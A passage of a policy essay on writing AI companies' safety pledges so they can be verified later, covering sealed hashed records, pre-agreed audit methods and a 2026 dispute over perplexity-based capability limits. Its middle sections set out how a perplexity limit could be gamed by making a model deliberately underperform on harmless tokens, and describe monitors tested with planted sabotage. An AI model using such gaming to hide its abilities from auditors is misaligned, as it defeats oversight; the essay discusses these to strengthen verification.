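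With federal approval or resident evaluators, the government would no longer need a company's own framework to set the standard of conduct, or a lawsuit to get evidence. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and in September Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked.

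## How to write a pledge that cannot yet be verified

If a company makes a pledge in 2026, a verifier with much better tools may check it in 2029. The pledge's wording and the records the company kept will partly determine what the verifier can establish. Until then nobody can test the pledge, and there are reasonable arguments for both exact and loose wording.

### The case for exact wording

To tell whether a company kept its pledge, a checker needs to know the quantity it promised to control, the threshold, the period, the evidence that counts and who judges the result. Wang and colleagues also recommended naming a specific goal and the evidence for it. OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for safety had a quantity and a percentage, but no yearly schedule, required evidence or judge. If OpenAI had promised "at least 5% in each of the four years, as counted by an outside accountant", that accountant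 could have used the first year's records to determine whether OpenAI had kept its promise that year.

A company can write all this down before anyone can measure the quantity. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was exact long before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how to measure a test's yield, so better measurements could eventually narrow the dispute.

Koremenos (2011), who studies how states design treaties, notes that extremely precise wording may also remove the need for a procedure to settle disputes over interpretation. A vaguer AI pledge may therefore need one. If a company can't yet define "adequate monitoring", it can at least name the person or body that will decide whether its monitoring is adequate.

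### The case for looser wording

Much of the opposing argument comes from research on "soft law" (international agreements that are not legally binding). Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its depth, or how much it requires, and from how compliance is reviewed. Governments often trade one of these for another. If they insist on a binding text, they may accept only modest duties, whereas a non-binding text can contain more ambitious promises and is easier to revise.

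Uncertainty about how burdensome a commitment will be has a similar effect. States facing it tend to be cautious and often agree to little more than they already do (Raustiala 2010, *Information and International Agreements*). Suppose an AI company thinks it can spend between 5% and 25% of its compute on safety, depending on how the business goes. If it expects heavy penalties for missing an exact target, it will promise 5%. If it can announce an aim without much risk, it might promise 20% and deliver 15%. It would then have broken its pledge but spent three times as much compute on safety as the 5% promise required. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* allows for such cases by treating compliance and effectiveness as separate scales, so a rule can score low on the first and high on the second.

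Guzman argues in *The Design of International Agreements* that the features that improve compliance also make a violation more damaging to the parties. An AI company with good reason to depart from a precise, heavily publicised pledge would lose more trust by doing so than if it had made only a loose statement of intent.

There is also a practical argument for flexibility. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators turned them into rules. A voluntary period lets companies find out which practices work, so legislators can avoid writing a bad one into law.

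These are reasons to leave a pledge non-binding and easy to revise, but not to leave it vague. A non-binding pledge can contain a number and a date, as Anthropic's goal for finding ways past its own weapons filters did. It can also include a clear procedure for changing the text. In *International Soft Law*, however, Guzman and Meyer found no consensus among researchers on why states use soft law, or even on whether it is a coherent category.

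A better objection is that exact wording can shrink a promise to what somebody can measure, in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about unmeasured work. A company can reduce this risk by opening the pledge with a broad purpose, such as "we will keep our models under control", and listing exact duties underneath. The purpose would then guide later revisions, and a company that met every duty but defeated the purpose would at least have to explain itself.

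### Sealed records

Anyone who later checks the pledge will need evidence from the years before checks were possible. The pledge should therefore commit the company to keeping logs of training jobs, saved copies of models, dated test results, and the documents managers read before approving a release, and it should specify how long each will be kept. It must exclude users' conversations if the company has also promised to delete them.

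Records on the company's own servers prove little if staff could have edited them, so the company publishes a hash of each file in a log that it can't alter. A typical hash is 32 bytes regardless of the file's size, so a year of daily hashes would fit in 12 kilobytes. An auditor who receives a file years later can check it against its hash. Mathematicians have broken older hash functions, so a company making a long-lasting pledge should hash each file with two different functions and publish both results.

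A short file needs extra protection. Suppose it contains only the share of compute that went to safety, as a whole percentage. There are 101 possible values, and a rival could hash them all and see which one matches the published hash. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keeping that number secret until it discloses the file.

The company may also want to open one record without opening the rest. It can do this by hashing every record separately, joining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating the pairing and hashing until one hash is left. It then publishes that hash. To prove that a record was in the set, it shows the record and one neighbouring hash from each round, which for a million records means 20 hashes. An auditor investigating one training run would learn nothing about the other records.

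A company could seal a false record. It could also seal one file that shows 5% and another that shows 20%, then open whichever suits it. The pledge should therefore allow only one numbered entry a day and let the auditor open any of them. It should also count a missing file as a breach, or the company could destroy unfavorable ones. Lying would be harder still if the company's cloud provider sealed its own billing records on the same days, because the two sets would have to agree when opened.

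### Agreeing now to later checks

A company can promise not to obstruct checks that nobody can carry out yet, much as the SALT agreements banned interference with the satellites used to verify them. It might agree to keep certain deception probes out of training, and not to sign contracts that stop cloud providers or former employees from answering an auditor's questions. An auditor could detect a breach by finding such a contract, or a probe in the training code, even without being able to tell whether the model is deceptive. The pledge would restrict the company and rule out any improvement it could have got by training against those probes.

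It can also accept a method of verification before the method works. Suppose a company promises to give a checker signed records of all its training jobs within six months of a named laboratory showing that the method:

- finds at least nine in ten hidden jobs that use 1% or more of a cluster's chips;
- raises a false alarm in fewer than one audit in a hundred;
- slows the chips by less than 5%.

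When the laboratory reports success, the company can't easily call the method immature, because it has already defined what mature means. But if the company never gives the laboratory access to its chips, nobody may ever meet the standard. The data exchange in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty stalled in a similar way because it had to wait for ratification. The company should therefore agree to trials straight away.

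Conditions can also help with promises that make sense only if competitors join in. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' commitments, suggests that a company commit to act once it is assured that all other leading developers will too, and explain how it could get that assurance. Anthropic's 2026 policy contains conditions about competitors, but the company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. The promise would be worth more if the company named an outside body to collect that information.

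A notice clause would require a company to publish any new wording of its pledge, with its reasons, say, 90 days before the old wording lapsed. After employees protested in 2018, Google announced that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google had officially removed the commitment by February 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Under a 90-day clause, Anthropic's change to the footnote on 14 May 2025 could not have applied to the model it released eight days later. Companies sometimes need to correct a mistake quickly, so the delay should apply only to changes that loosen the pledge, and somebody other than the company would have to decide which changes those are.

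Some promises rest on a judgement that no test can settle, such as the judgement that a model is very unlikely to have a hidden goal. The company can state its confidence as a number. If it makes 40 claims over several years at 95% confidence each, about two should turn out false. If eight do, and the claims are independent, the chance that a company with accurate judgement would get that result is less than one in a thousand. With only four claims, readers would learn very little. The method also fails if nobody ever finds out whether the claims were true.

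### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a pledge that would benefit from most of these devices. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and suggested perplexity as a measure. A developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

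Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pN) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower perplexity is better, and developers measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

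OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This loss is an attractive measure for a pledge because it is still changing, while many ordinary benchmarks can no longer distinguish the best models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also consider this loss harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

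Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea on 4 December and published his company's loss curve, but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that o3's loss was also roughly the same as GPT-4o's. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's scores show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and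 GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss set just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how fast models improve when perplexity stays the same. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so a cap on perplexity might at most halve the pace (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75% of the normal pace). Ivanov is unsure that this would hold for the leading closed models, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

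Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could make the number look worse at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one. Anyone would notice that, but a subtler version could work. Suppose a company trains a model to give a probability of one in a million, instead of one half, to some harmless tokens that make up 1% of the test. Its loss rises by

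0.01 × (ln 1,000,000 − ln 2) ≈ 0.13,

which would hide about ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to give the model some extra training to see whether hidden ability comes out. They concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming, for instance when a company changes how it divides text into tokens.

Finally, a limit only on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intended. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

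Limits on training compute have had a similar problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining could become less effective as companies turned to other methods. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply.

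Kaplan would track loss, along with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers another measure, the time since a model finished training. Companies could use a model for AI research only once some months, perhaps nine, had passed. An auditor could check much of this from dated records, without measuring the model's capability.

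These criticisms are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they aren't reasons to make a pledge vaguer. Kaplan could make them only because Pachocki had named a measure. Larsen and colleagues list several of the same faults and still support the limit as a standard that companies could improve over time, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

The rest of the proposal is much less exact. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh on an opening proposal, but it would be fair if companies signed the text as it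 stands.

### One pledge, rewritten

Pachocki argues that developers should commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches "a certain concrete milestone". The table turns this into a pledge by one company. The "assessor" is an outside body the company would name, and all the figures are illustrative.

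| Rewritten clause | What it makes checkable | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor will measure each base model's loss per byte on secret text, and score each finished model on a capability index with private questions. | Whether the scores are right, and how they compare with other companies' | The company's choice of test |
| No model may beat our best results of 1 December 2026 by more than 0.02 in loss or 8 points on the index. | Whether a particular model crossed the limit | Room for judgement about a model that scores low but is dangerous |
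| The limit covers models that only our staff use, and lasts until 31 December 2027. | Whether the company kept to the limit in a fixed period | Secrecy about unreleased models; any limit after 2027 |
| We may pass the limit sooner if our monitors catch 190 of 200 acts of sabotage planted by the assessor and flag under 1% of ordinary tasks. | Whether the company reached the milestone | The aim of understanding the model |
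| We will log every training job, publish hashes of the log daily and keep it for five years. | Whether anyone altered the log afterwards | The option of discarding embarrassing records |
| Once the assessor finds a method that detects nine in ten hidden jobs using 1% of our chips, we will adopt it within six months. | Later, whether the log is complete | Control over when closer inspection begins |
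| The assessor will decide whether we have complied, and publish the decision. | Whether an outsider thinks the company kept its word | The last word |
| We will give 90 days' notice, with reasons, before loosening any clause, and no change will apply to a model already in training. | Whether the company changed a rule to suit a model | A quick response to mistakes or rivals |

The first clause uses loss per byte because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.2 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.5 per token. Both have a total loss of 300, or 0.3 per byte, although the second model looks worse when loss is measured per token.

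Each limit allows roughly six months of progress. The estimate for loss assumes OpenAI's 2026 rate and four bytes per token. The estimate for the index assumes Epoch's trend for the frontier, which Ivanov gives as 16.6 points a year. Using both limits closes the gap that Kaplan identified, because a model that gained its abilities through reinforcement learning would still reach the limit on the index. It also makes gaming harder, since a company that deliberately worsened its model's loss would also have to hide the model's abilities from the assessor's private questions.

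The monitor test is large enough that a monitor is unlikely to pass by luck. One that really catches only 90% of sabotage would catch 190 or more of the 200 planted acts about 1% of the time. But a model's own sabotage may be harder to spot than anything the assessor plants, and catching sabotage is a narrower achievement than understanding why the model did it. Pachocki's sentence requires both. The company could keep "understand" in a statement of purpose, but nobody could yet hold the company to it.

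An end date keeps the numbers from becoming absurd, and the typical treaty has one, as Koremenos found from a random sample in *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016). For an AI limit, though, expiry risks what Larsen and colleagues call "overhang". The company could keep discovering better training methods during the 13 months without using them. At Epoch's trend, it would have about 10 points of unused progress by the end and could release much of it soon afterwards. The assessor could instead raise the limit in small steps, or the company could extend the pledge to cover research on training methods, though that part would be much harder to check.

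The rewritten pledge also drops the word "common", since one company can't promise what its rivals will do. It could add that the limit takes effect only once the assessor confirms that named competitors have accepted the same terms, and that the company will measure, log and publish until then. A cautious company would find that version much easier to sign, but the pledge wouldn't limit what it could build until the last named competitor joined.
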